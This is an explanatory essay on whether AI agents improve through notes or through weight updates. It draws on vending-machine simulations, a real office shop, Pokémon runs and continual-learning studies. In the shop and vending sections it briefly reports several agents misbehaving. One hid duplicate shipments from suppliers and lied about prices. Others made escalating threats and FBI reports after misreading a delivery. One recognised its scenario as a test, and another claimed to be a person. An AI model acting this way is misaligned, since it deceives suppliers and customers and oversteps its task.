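An AI agent running a shop can write down what a supplier charges, and one playing a game can write down which doors it has tried. No test suite or proof checker will catch a wrong note. These agents show whether a system with fixed weights can use notes to improve with experience when it has to judge the notes for itself. Early agents often failed to do this, and some spent days acting on one false belief. Current agents do much better, though a bad note can still waste a lot of their time.

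### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested agents in *Vending-Bench*, a long simulation of a simple vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email, and another language model writes their replies. It also sets prices and sends a helper agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.

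A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens. For anything older, it has three kinds of external memory: a scratchpad, a store that keeps each item under a name, and a database it can search by meaning. The researchers planned five runs for each model. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played for five hours.

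| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Day the window filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | One attempt only | – | Did not stop |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

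Even the best models had runs that went badly wrong, usually after the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and that morning the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error, where a person would have waited or checked again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action every day and cut its deadline from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, it typed out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

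The memory tools made little difference. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day on the scratchpad and never reread it. The person wrote down only what they would need again, such as suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

### Forgetting or misreading

Backlund and Petersson measured the correlation between the day each model's context window became full and the day its sales stopped. It was only 0.167, where 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and they concluded that the breakdowns did not come from memory limits. Lasting learning is a remedy for forgetting, but if an agent fails because it draws the wrong conclusion from an email it can still see, a better memory might only preserve that conclusion for longer.

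However, the correlation only weakly supports that view. It is based on averages for nine models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to about 0.81. Once the window is full, each new message pushes an old one out, so forgetting could cause problems weeks later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, as one would expect if forgetting contributed.

The logs of individual runs are more convincing. Most models took a month or more to fill the context window, so a delivery email from a few days earlier would normally still have been in view when the agent misread it. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Forgetting may have contributed to some collapses, but the typical one began with poor judgement. Lasting learning could still have helped, since an agent that had learned from one delivery that goods can arrive in the afternoon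 would not overreact the next time. A written note could have served the same purpose, if the agent had worked out what to write.

### A full year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of the test, runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. Agents need these tools because a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts the context limit at 69,000 tokens, so an agent can see roughly a thousandth of its output at a time.

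GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ended many of the early runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

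A high balance doesn't prove that an agent learned anything during the year, because a model that started with a sensible strategy and stuck to it would also do well. Memory still seems to be a problem. Andon Labs finds that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. Notes can also preserve bad conduct. Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers in its notes.

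Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, less than half as much as Opus 5. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 identified the scenario as a test and recalled the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its difficulty seems to have come partly from its prior knowledge, a problem that better notes would not have fixed.

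### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it for about a month in early 2025 under the name Claudius. Its tools included web search, notes, and a way to talk to customers on Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*.

Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* describes how Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money. It set prices wrongly, invented a payment account and sold tungsten cubes at a loss. On 1 April it insisted that it was a person who would deliver products while wearing a blazer. It was also bad at keeping to what it had learned. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, it agreed to end staff discounts, then brought them back within days. Claudius did find suppliers for unusual requests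 quickly. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that a better set-up and a better model would both help.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on it, and the company's chart of profits shows that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end. Three kinds of change might explain this:

- Better models. AllMind's *Project Vend* records an upgrade from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5.
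- Better tools. Claudius got software for tracking customers, a view of its stock, and two colleagues, also AI agents: a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a designer of merchandise.
- Remembered lessons. Claudius now had to look up a product's price and delivery time before making an offer, because people had noticed that it agreed to requests too readily.

Nobody tested these changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Anthropic gives much of the credit to changes in the set-up, but also says that it kept adjusting the system throughout, so the phases weren't clearly separated. Some of the new tools served as a memory, since an agent can use customer records to look up what happened last month even if it didn't make a note at the time. The third change is the most interesting here because people drew the lesson and turned it into a rule, and there is little sign that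 Claudius could have done this for itself. The Decoder reports that even after the changes, customers could manipulate Claudius and it made legal mistakes.

Andon Labs has since set agents a harder task, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which they think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses it lists, including one that prints funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Many new businesses started by people also lose money, so these results are not strong evidence about notes in particular.

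### A false note about a cave

In early 2025 David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began streaming Claude's attempts to play *Pokémon Red*. To finish this children's game, the player explores towns and caves, wins eight badges, and then beats four experts called the Elite Four and a champion. A run takes far more steps than fit in a context window, so the model kept a knowledge base. Liu explains in *Claude Plays Pokemon* that the harness also compacted the conversation whenever it grew too long. A second copy of Claude critiqued the first one's play.

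At one point all of Claude's Pokémon fainted in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game, and the game returned Claude to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, as it always does. Mills's *The Blackout Strategy* reports that Claude wrongly concluded it was now on the far side of the cave and added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements. Whenever it entered the cave again, it thought it had gone backwards, so it left the way it had come in. The critic agreed that Claude had finished with Mt. Moon. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude also deleted all its notes on the cave.

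Claude took 69 hours to get past the area, and did so only after the critic recognised the loop. This kind of mistake is hard to correct because acting on the note kept Claude away from the part of the cave that would have proved the note wrong. The critic also offered little protection, since it had accepted the same mistaken belief.

A small model did even worse in a later experiment, described in qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run.

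### How much the surrounding software helped

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished *Red*, but it had much more help than Claude. The Decoder describes a harness that gave Gemini data from the game's memory and a text map of everywhere it had been. Gemini could also call on other copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. The developer, Joel Zhang, improved the harness during the first run and, as *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) acknowledges, once told Gemini how to get an item it needed. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes Zhang attributing Gemini's better performance to a better framework. Even with this help, Gemini needed more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*.

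The map may have been the difference that mattered most for memory. It was external memory that software wrote from the game's data, so Gemini could not fill it with wrong guesses about where it had been. Claude had to write its own record, and any mistake about its position could end up there. Few jobs outside games come with a map like that. A business could automatically record its sales and stock, for instance, but not why a customer stopped ordering.

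Letting a model add its own labels to the map seems to help less. In *Research Notes*, an experimenter gave several models a tool for attaching permanent labels to places. The benefits were immediate but small. For example, a model no longer forgot that it had seen the Pokémon Center, but it still got lost in other ways.

Better models also made a large difference. Zhang later ran Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges.

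### From Mt. Moon to the end of the game

Claude's progress was slower, but its harness stayed simpler. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* follows three models through *Red*. Opus 4.5 lost more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept treating objects on the floor as worthless, and the key it needed was one of them. It then did well in the Safari Zone, where it searched methodically and later used its notes to go straight back for an item it had missed. In the next big building, where switches open and close barriers, it kept writing mistakes into its notes and needed 112,000 steps.

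Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 could see the switches but often treated them as decoration. It once had a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it then deleted the note while tidying its files.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and it could press more buttons in one step. He had also removed some help, including the critic. According to the account, most of the success came from better vision, and the new model was probably not a big leap in intelligence. Notes also helped, since Opus 4.7 recorded how it had solved the boulder puzzles and could quickly solve them again. No one has tried the older models in the newest harness, so it is uncertain how much the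 model and the harness each contributed.

Claude Fable 5 then finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots. Anthropic says the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. To check this, qingze built a similar harness. The harness summarised the history every 20 turns and showed the model its own notes on every turn. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Early on it bumped into a ledge, worked out that it could only cross ledges downwards, and wrote that down. It never had trouble with ledges again, though it tested some walls more than once.

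But qingze read the model's reasoning and found that it often knew what would happen next in the game, even though it was instructed not to rely on what it remembered. At turn 78, it expected its rival to choose a particular Pokémon and start a fight, though neither had happened yet. Prior knowledge helped the model here, as textbooks helped with the C compiler, so the Pokémon results overstate what an agent could do from its notes in a world that nobody had written about.

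### Better notes without new memories

Newer models take more useful notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, many of them records of what characters had said, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had won three badges and had 10 files organized in folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, such as how to beat a troublesome opponent before it could attack. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, models that compacted their own context also improved. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent, Opus 4.5 68 percent and Opus 4.6 84 percent. Part of that gain may come from better research rather than better summaries.

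The most direct evidence that notes help an agent improve comes from the card game *Slay the Spire*. Anthropic had two models play it with and without files they could keep. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The game shuffles its cards and maps each time, so a memorised walkthrough is less useful than in Pokémon. Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind this comparison, so even Fable 5's gain could be small.

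Doubting a note seems harder to learn than writing one. *On Getting Unstuck* reports that when Opus 4.7 was asked what the Pokémon failures had in common, it replied that Claude had written down a false belief and then acted as though it were true. That is a fair diagnosis, but Opus 4.7 could not have been remembering those runs. After the disaster with the small model, qingze added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and retest any claim that the player was stuck. Such an instruction is easy to add and reaches every session, but it doesn't identify which of the agent's hundred notes is wrong, and testing them all would remove much of the benefit of having notes.

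A note also doesn't show how sure its writer was. Similarly, the code that the DeepSeek model inherited didn't show that part of it was a guess. An agent could routinely record where each claim came from and when the claim was last checked. In its list of lessons, Opus 4.6 did this for one wall in the game, marking it as confirmed solid and giving the step number.

Newer models have therefore overcome most of the early failures without updating their weights during use. They seldom break down when a delivery is late, and they can finish a game in which earlier models got stuck for days in the first cave. But each of these models came with new weights from its developer, and note-keeping improved mainly from one model to the next, not within a run. Claudius got better at running a shop largely because people changed the model and the rules it worked under. Apart from *Slay the Spire*, these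 cases give little evidence of an agent steadily improving at its work through notes alone, the way a shopkeeper might improve over several years.

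## Experiments comparing notes with weight updates

The agents that ran shops and played games kept notes but never updated their weights during use, so their results don't show whether notes or weight updates work better. Several teams have compared the two directly, mostly with small models. Models usually do better with a fact when they can read it than when they learned it through training. Weight updates may work better for skills that are hard to put into words, but the evidence for this is limited.

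### How each method stores something new

Suppose a shop decides that refunds over $500 now need a manager's approval. It could get this rule to an AI agent in six ways:

1. Text in context. The shop adds the rule to the model's instructions. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key is what later tokens can match, and the value is the information they receive if they do. When a customer asks about a refund, the model matches the question against the keys and blends the values, with most coming from the best matches.
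2. Retrieved notes. The harness keeps the rule in a file and adds it to the context window when a customer mentions refunds.
3. Fine-tuning. Engineers train the model on sample requests until it gives the right answers without seeing the rule.
4. Small add-on weights. Engineers do the same training with LoRA, then keep the correction separate or merge it into the model.
5. Compressed context. The weights stay frozen, and training produces a short block of keys and values that stands in for a long document. A method called Cartridges does this.
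6. Training during use. The model adjusts some of its weights as it reads. One version, In-place TTT, undoes the adjustment before the next input, so it doesn't produce lasting learning.

Reading works through a short formula. If q is the question's query and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, the blend is

Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ),

leaving out a scaling factor. The shares aᵢ add up to one, so irrelevant text can crowd out the text that matters. Suppose the right token's match score is 10 points above every other token's. Among 10,000 other tokens it gets about 69 percent of the blend, but among a million it gets only 2 percent. Real models have many layers and can learn sharper matches, so they do better than this, but it is one reason why extra text can hurt. In the standard design, reading n tokens also takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a text twice as long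 needs four times as many.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught the facts one at a time, training a LoRA correction for each and merging it into the weights before starting the next. They tested whether the model could recall the facts and whether it could use them, for example to work out if a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

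When the training data repeated the same statement, the model could often recite a fact but not use it, rather like H.D., whose learning was similarly narrow. After training on the twentieth fact, it correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19. A second model, trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, answered 46 percent correctly. When the researchers also put the facts in this second model's prompt, it correctly answered 77 percent of the questions that required applying or combining them.

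How well a fact survived depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. In a separate test, they taught one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples to teach the ten raised the score on the original fact by about 38 percentage points. Changing how they taught the original fact made no clear difference.

Even after the model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it, it still assigned a higher probability to a sentence stating that fact than it had before training. A median of 69 percent of the original increase in log-probability remained. Most of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact, so the newest material seems to have interfered with recall.

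Training the model on twenty facts with varied examples also lowered its score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, from 81 to 62 percent. Few companies would accept that loss to teach a model twenty facts. However, most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, and interference may be weaker in larger models. O'Neill and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, pushing successive corrections towards right angles with one another, but it barely changed the results.

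### Knowing a fact without being able to use it

Putting text in context can also support more kinds of reasoning than fine-tuning on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash new material in context with fine-tuning it on the same material. In one test, the material named fictional celebrities before describing them, for instance introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time." When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, while the model with the whole dataset in its context window was almost always right.

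Reading also beat fine-tuning on simple logic, such as working out from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp" that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, because the model could reach the same answer from other facts. Reading hardly helped with categories when the material gave only one fact about them.

The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model read the material and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on this larger set often did better than one that had only read the original material. But the method takes extra computing, and the new examples have to include the kinds of inference that will matter later.

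In *Latent learning* (2025), a second team, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, tested whether models can fail to use information stored in their weights. They trained models from scratch on codebooks, which each listed codes for 40 symbols. For some symbols, a model saw the code in the codebook but never saw an example of a message that used it. The model could recite the whole codebook from memory, and it could encode those symbols with the codebook in front of it, but it almost always failed without the codebook. It did very well when the researchers put the right codebook back into the context window among some irrelevant ones.

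The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they weren't hungry or thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they were. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue impairs some learning of this kind. The team suggests that retrieving old experiences could partly serve the same function in AI, in which case notes would still be useful even if weight updates were perfected.

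Their retrieval was unrealistically good, though, because the researchers always supplied a relevant document, which a real agent would have to find. Models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. Without training documents in which one part helped with another, they scored only about 12 percent on a test of reversed facts and 6 percent on the codebooks. In mazes, retrieval helped agents reach objects they had passed but never been told to find, but they still often failed.

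### Eight methods in four changing settings

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, used Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode turned off. They gave the model material in stages and tested eight methods of learning from each stage.

| Family | Methods | What changes |
|---|---|---|
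| Prompts | GEPA, ACE | GEPA rewrites the instructions; ACE edits a playbook of lessons |
| Fine-tuning on supplied examples | SFT, SDFT | The weights; SDFT also keeps the model close to its previous version |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | The weights, using the model's own better and worse answers |
| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A block of keys and values, or a small part of the weights |

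After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage. If R(i, j) is the score on stage j after training up to stage i, then R(K, j) − R(j, j) is how much the score on stage j changed between the end of that stage and the end of the final stage, K. A negative number means forgetting. R(j−1, j) − R(0, j) shows whether training on earlier stages helped with stage j before the model had trained on it.

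The first setting had three unrelated tasks with 500 training examples each: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA improved by almost 40 percent on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while training on biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. The two compression methods mostly stayed flat or got worse.

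This was a harsh test of prompts because GEPA had to use a single prompt as it moved through all three subjects, whereas an agent could keep a file for each subject and open the right one. The scoring also gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors that the biology prompt caused in the financial answers.

The second setting used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 at the last of three stages, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model without the same trade-off. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning handles changed facts best.

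That conclusion looks weaker after a rerun described in an appendix. Many of the "changes" were only formatting edits, so the rerun excluded them and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Most of the harm to unchanged facts then disappeared. Models trained with SFT and SDFT learned almost nothing, while those trained with GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. That gain of about five points is small, and the study did not test the obvious alternative of looking up the current Wikipedia page when somebody asks a question.

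In the third setting, the model trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, in order, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. This task comes closest to tacit skill, since any pattern is faint and hard to state as a rule. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 percent, while Cartridges stayed at about 55 to 58 percent. GEPA wrote generic financial advice into its prompt, and both prompt methods got worse at predicting future years.

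GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did badly too. It samples several answers to a question and makes the ones that score above average more likely, so when a share price rises by chance, it reinforces the answers that happened to predict the rise. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the paper that introduced SDFT, point out that reinforcement learning also needs a way of scoring answers, which often doesn't exist. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can still cause severe forgetting in models that handle both images and text.

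SDFT's 62 percent could be luck. The test had 50 reports for each year, so if the final figure covers only 2020, SDFT got 31 of 50 right. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of eight such guessers would about 40 percent of the time.

The last setting gave agents chains of steps in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, ACE's playbook raised the success of a larger Qwen model from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on successful runs by stronger models raised its success from zero to 40 percent, but it succeeded on only 6.7 percent of ten-step chains. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from stronger models' runs instead of its own. The researchers also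 kept no separate chains for testing the playbook.

They conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most settings. That may be true of the model they tested, but newer and larger models write much better notes, as the models playing Pokémon did. Prompts are also cheaper for small changes. All the prompt experiments, including development, cost about $1,000. Each stage of training took up to an hour on eight high-end chips, for 500 examples.

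### Learning new rules from context

Notes are useful only if a model can learn from what it reads. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks based on material that models could not have learned in training. For example, experts invented a country's legal system or altered scientific definitions. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent, and the average was 17.2 percent. The average was 11.8 percent on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation.

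The material averaged about 10,400 tokens and never exceeded 65,000, so all of it fit in the context window. Models often ignored part of it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tried twelve ways of managing the material and found limited gains over giving the model all of it at once.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement on a checklist averaging 16.6 items. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each requirement would solve about 17 percent of tasks. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since these tests in February 2026, so the scores don't show how well current models learn from context.

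Keeping the full record of earlier work in context can work better than taking notes on it. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives agents sequences of related tasks and measures how well they use earlier tasks in later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 with its earlier work left in context and 0.132 with a notepad, for about $30 either way. GPT-5.4 scored 0.189 with plain context, 0.148 with a memory tool called Mem0, and 0.104 with a notepad. So an agent probably shouldn't rely on notes alone while the full record still fits in context.

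### Very long texts

A model may accept a long text without being able to use all of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) distinguish three kinds of task in *Recursive Language Models*. Finding one sentence requires the same small piece of information however long the text is. OOLONG, a test of long-context reasoning, requires classifying nearly every line and counting the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length. A harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, requires comparing nearly every pair of lines, and a thousand lines make almost 500,000 pairs.

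GPT-5 could accept 272,000 tokens, but it scored only 44 percent on the OOLONG benchmark at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 percent on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000. It was much better at finding single sentences, so success at that task is weak evidence that a model can draw a conclusion from a year of its own records.

The researchers' solution is to keep the text out of the context window and let the model search it with code:

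1. The harness stores the text in a programming session and tells the model how long it is and how it begins.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search for words or split it up.
3. The code can send each part to a fresh copy of a model and save the answers.
4. The model combines the saved answers, seeing only short extracts along the way.

The key feature, described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), is that each copy sees only its own part of the problem and returns only its answer. The agents that worked on the zeros of the zeta function used written briefs in much the same way.

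| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Searching with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | Too long | 70.5% | 91.3% |
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 58.0% |

Searching with code cost between $0.11 and $0.99 per question on average. On OOLONG it cost about three times as much as asking GPT-5 directly. When the copies could call further copies, the score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76 percent. An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better on the 1,000 documents, at 94 percent, but got only 4.8 percent on OOLONG-Pairs. So storing the text outside the context window is enough for many searches, but sending parts to fresh copies matters when the answer depends on almost every line.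 GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may depend less on these methods.

### Whether context is enough

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that a frozen model with a long context window or a searchable store will not be enough. Longer contexts take more compute and make models less accurate. Retrieval can miss a relevant note because of its wording, and a store with no way to delete notes fills up with outdated ones. Most importantly, the model itself can't adapt when its work or its users' needs change fundamentally.

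They don't favour constant weight updates either, because of the cost and the risk of catastrophic forgetting. They propose that an agent keep new experience in an external store and occasionally train its core model on what has proved useful, somewhat like how developers retrain models between releases. They argue for this design in the paper but do not test it.

Searching with code addresses some of the objections to relying on context. The model doesn't have to hold the whole text in context at once, and it can have copies of itself read every part when a keyword search might miss something. Outdated notes are also manageable, since a person or an agent can delete them. But a model that searches ten million tokens of its own history will have to search them again the next day, and it won't get better at its job unless it saves what it finds.

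A developer can at least train the model to be good at searching before freezing it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model searching with code. Its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28 percent, and it worked more than three times as fast.

Tacit skill is the hardest part of the argument to answer. Someone who has handled thousands of complaints may sense which customer is about to leave without being able to explain how. A model could reread the old complaints each time, but it would have to find the pattern again, and a summary might omit it. The share-price test was too small to show that weight updates solve this problem. Training on a single mathematical or programming problem has produced clearer gains, but only where a computer could score every attempt.

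The table below gives a rough judgement of each method. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and the entries on tacit skill are the least certain.

| Method | New facts | Changed facts | Tacit skill | Cost per use | Removing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | Very good while the text fits | Good if the new text replaces the old | Limited to what the examples reveal | High for long texts | Easy: delete the text |
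| Retrieved notes | Good if the search finds them | Good if somebody removes the old note | Weak unless someone can describe the skill | Usually low; higher if copies read everything | Easy once somebody finds the wrong note |
| Fine-tuning | Fair with varied examples, poor with repetition | Small gains, mainly from reinforcement learning | Probably best, on thin evidence | Low, after expensive training | Hard |
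| LoRA | Fair, but later facts interfere | Little evidence | Promising on short web tasks | Low if all users share one correction | Easy if separate, hard once merged |
| Compressed context | Little gain so far | Little gain so far | Slight gain on share prices | Low, after training | Easy to discard a whole block, hard to correct one fact |
| Training during use | Little gain so far | Little gain so far | No gain from the version that resets | Extra computing for every input | Automatic if it resets, hard if changes last |

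## Retraining between releases

Agents got better at running shops and playing Pokémon mainly when a developer replaced the model with a better one. This suggests that AI systems could do without lasting learning in each copy if a fixed model kept notes and a successor trained on newer material soon took over both the job and the notes. Leading developers now release new models about every two months, and one company retrains a model on its users' reactions several times a day.

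### A successor that inherits the notes

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) sets out this plan. It assumes that nobody finds a good way to update weights during use, because of catastrophic forgetting and because a day's work provides too little data to train on. Instead, the model does a task with everything it needs in its context window, then writes two kinds of record:

- Memories are short notes that every later session loads automatically, such as a reminder that the company prefers German.
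- Documentation is a long account of what the model did and learned. It stays on disk, and later sessions open it when they need it.

Coding agents already work roughly like this. According to the post, their results are patchy because good memories are hard to write. The model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack and predict how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes also takes skill. The post reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it.

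The post therefore proposes training models to write and use notes before release:

1. A model attempts a task, then writes memories and documentation.
2. Fresh copies attempt more tasks with those records. The author's rough guess at a good mixture is 89 percent similar tasks, 10 percent unrelated ones and 1 percent exact repeats.
3. A program combines the scores and subtracts a penalty for long memories.
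4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high totals more likely.

In its simplest form, the reward would be

R = S₀ + S₁ + … + Sₙ − λL,

where S₀ is the score on the first task, S₁ to Sₙ are the scores on the later ones, L is the length of the memories and λ is the penalty per token. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The author had not tried this training, although developers have trained models to manage their own context in similar ways.

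When a new model comes out, it inherits both kinds of record and first shortens the memories. It may be able to write them more concisely, or drop facts it already learned in training.

The post gives an example with invented numbers. A context window holds 1,000,000 tokens, and the current task needs 500,000, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the space lasts

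500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

At a tenth of that rate, it lasts 500 days. The author considers the faster rate a worst case, because most memories could point to documentation. But some jobs may need long memories. A factory robot, for instance, might need a map and a record of every mistake it had made.

At the faster rate, halving a full set of memories would free 250,000 tokens, enough for only 25 more days. To last another 50 days with the same window, the successor would have to move all of the memories to disk or discard them. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so loading 500,000 tokens of memories costs $2 each time, before any discount for text the system has recently processed. Extra text can also make a model less accurate, so the successor might work badly long before it ran out of space.

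### Chess, expertise and private data

Several commenters on the post agreed that notes could take AI a long way, but some doubted that notes could replace learned skill. One argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but can't learn to play like the best humans that way, and saw no sign that larger models would soon manage it. The same might apply to becoming fluent in a new theory that a research team is still developing.

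The author replied that Claude can already play an invented game from written rules, and that a fresh copy would play better if earlier copies had written down their mistakes. This is plausible, but it only shows that notes can help a player improve. Strong players recognise thousands of positions without being able to explain them all, so a list of lessons may stop helping long before a player becomes that strong.

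The commenter also argued that storage doesn't prevent this kind of learning, since a model could keep a large block of numbers for each user instead of text. By the commenter's corrected estimate, using an 85-gigabyte block would cost about $10 per million tokens on current chips. But nobody has a method that reliably puts deep skills into such a block.

Another commenter compared a model's notes with a person's, saying that notes make precise work easier but take up working memory, whereas experts know their field without them. The author answered that people may need long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and that a model can read perhaps 100,000 words a second, compared with ten for a person. That is a good reply when the task is to find a fact, but a weaker one when the answer depends on combining thousands of notes, which models have found much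 harder than looking up one sentence.

A third objection was that businesses can't let a developer train on their internal work. The author pointed out that the plan doesn't require it, because private information stays in the records. But this also means a company's experience never becomes part of the model's weights.

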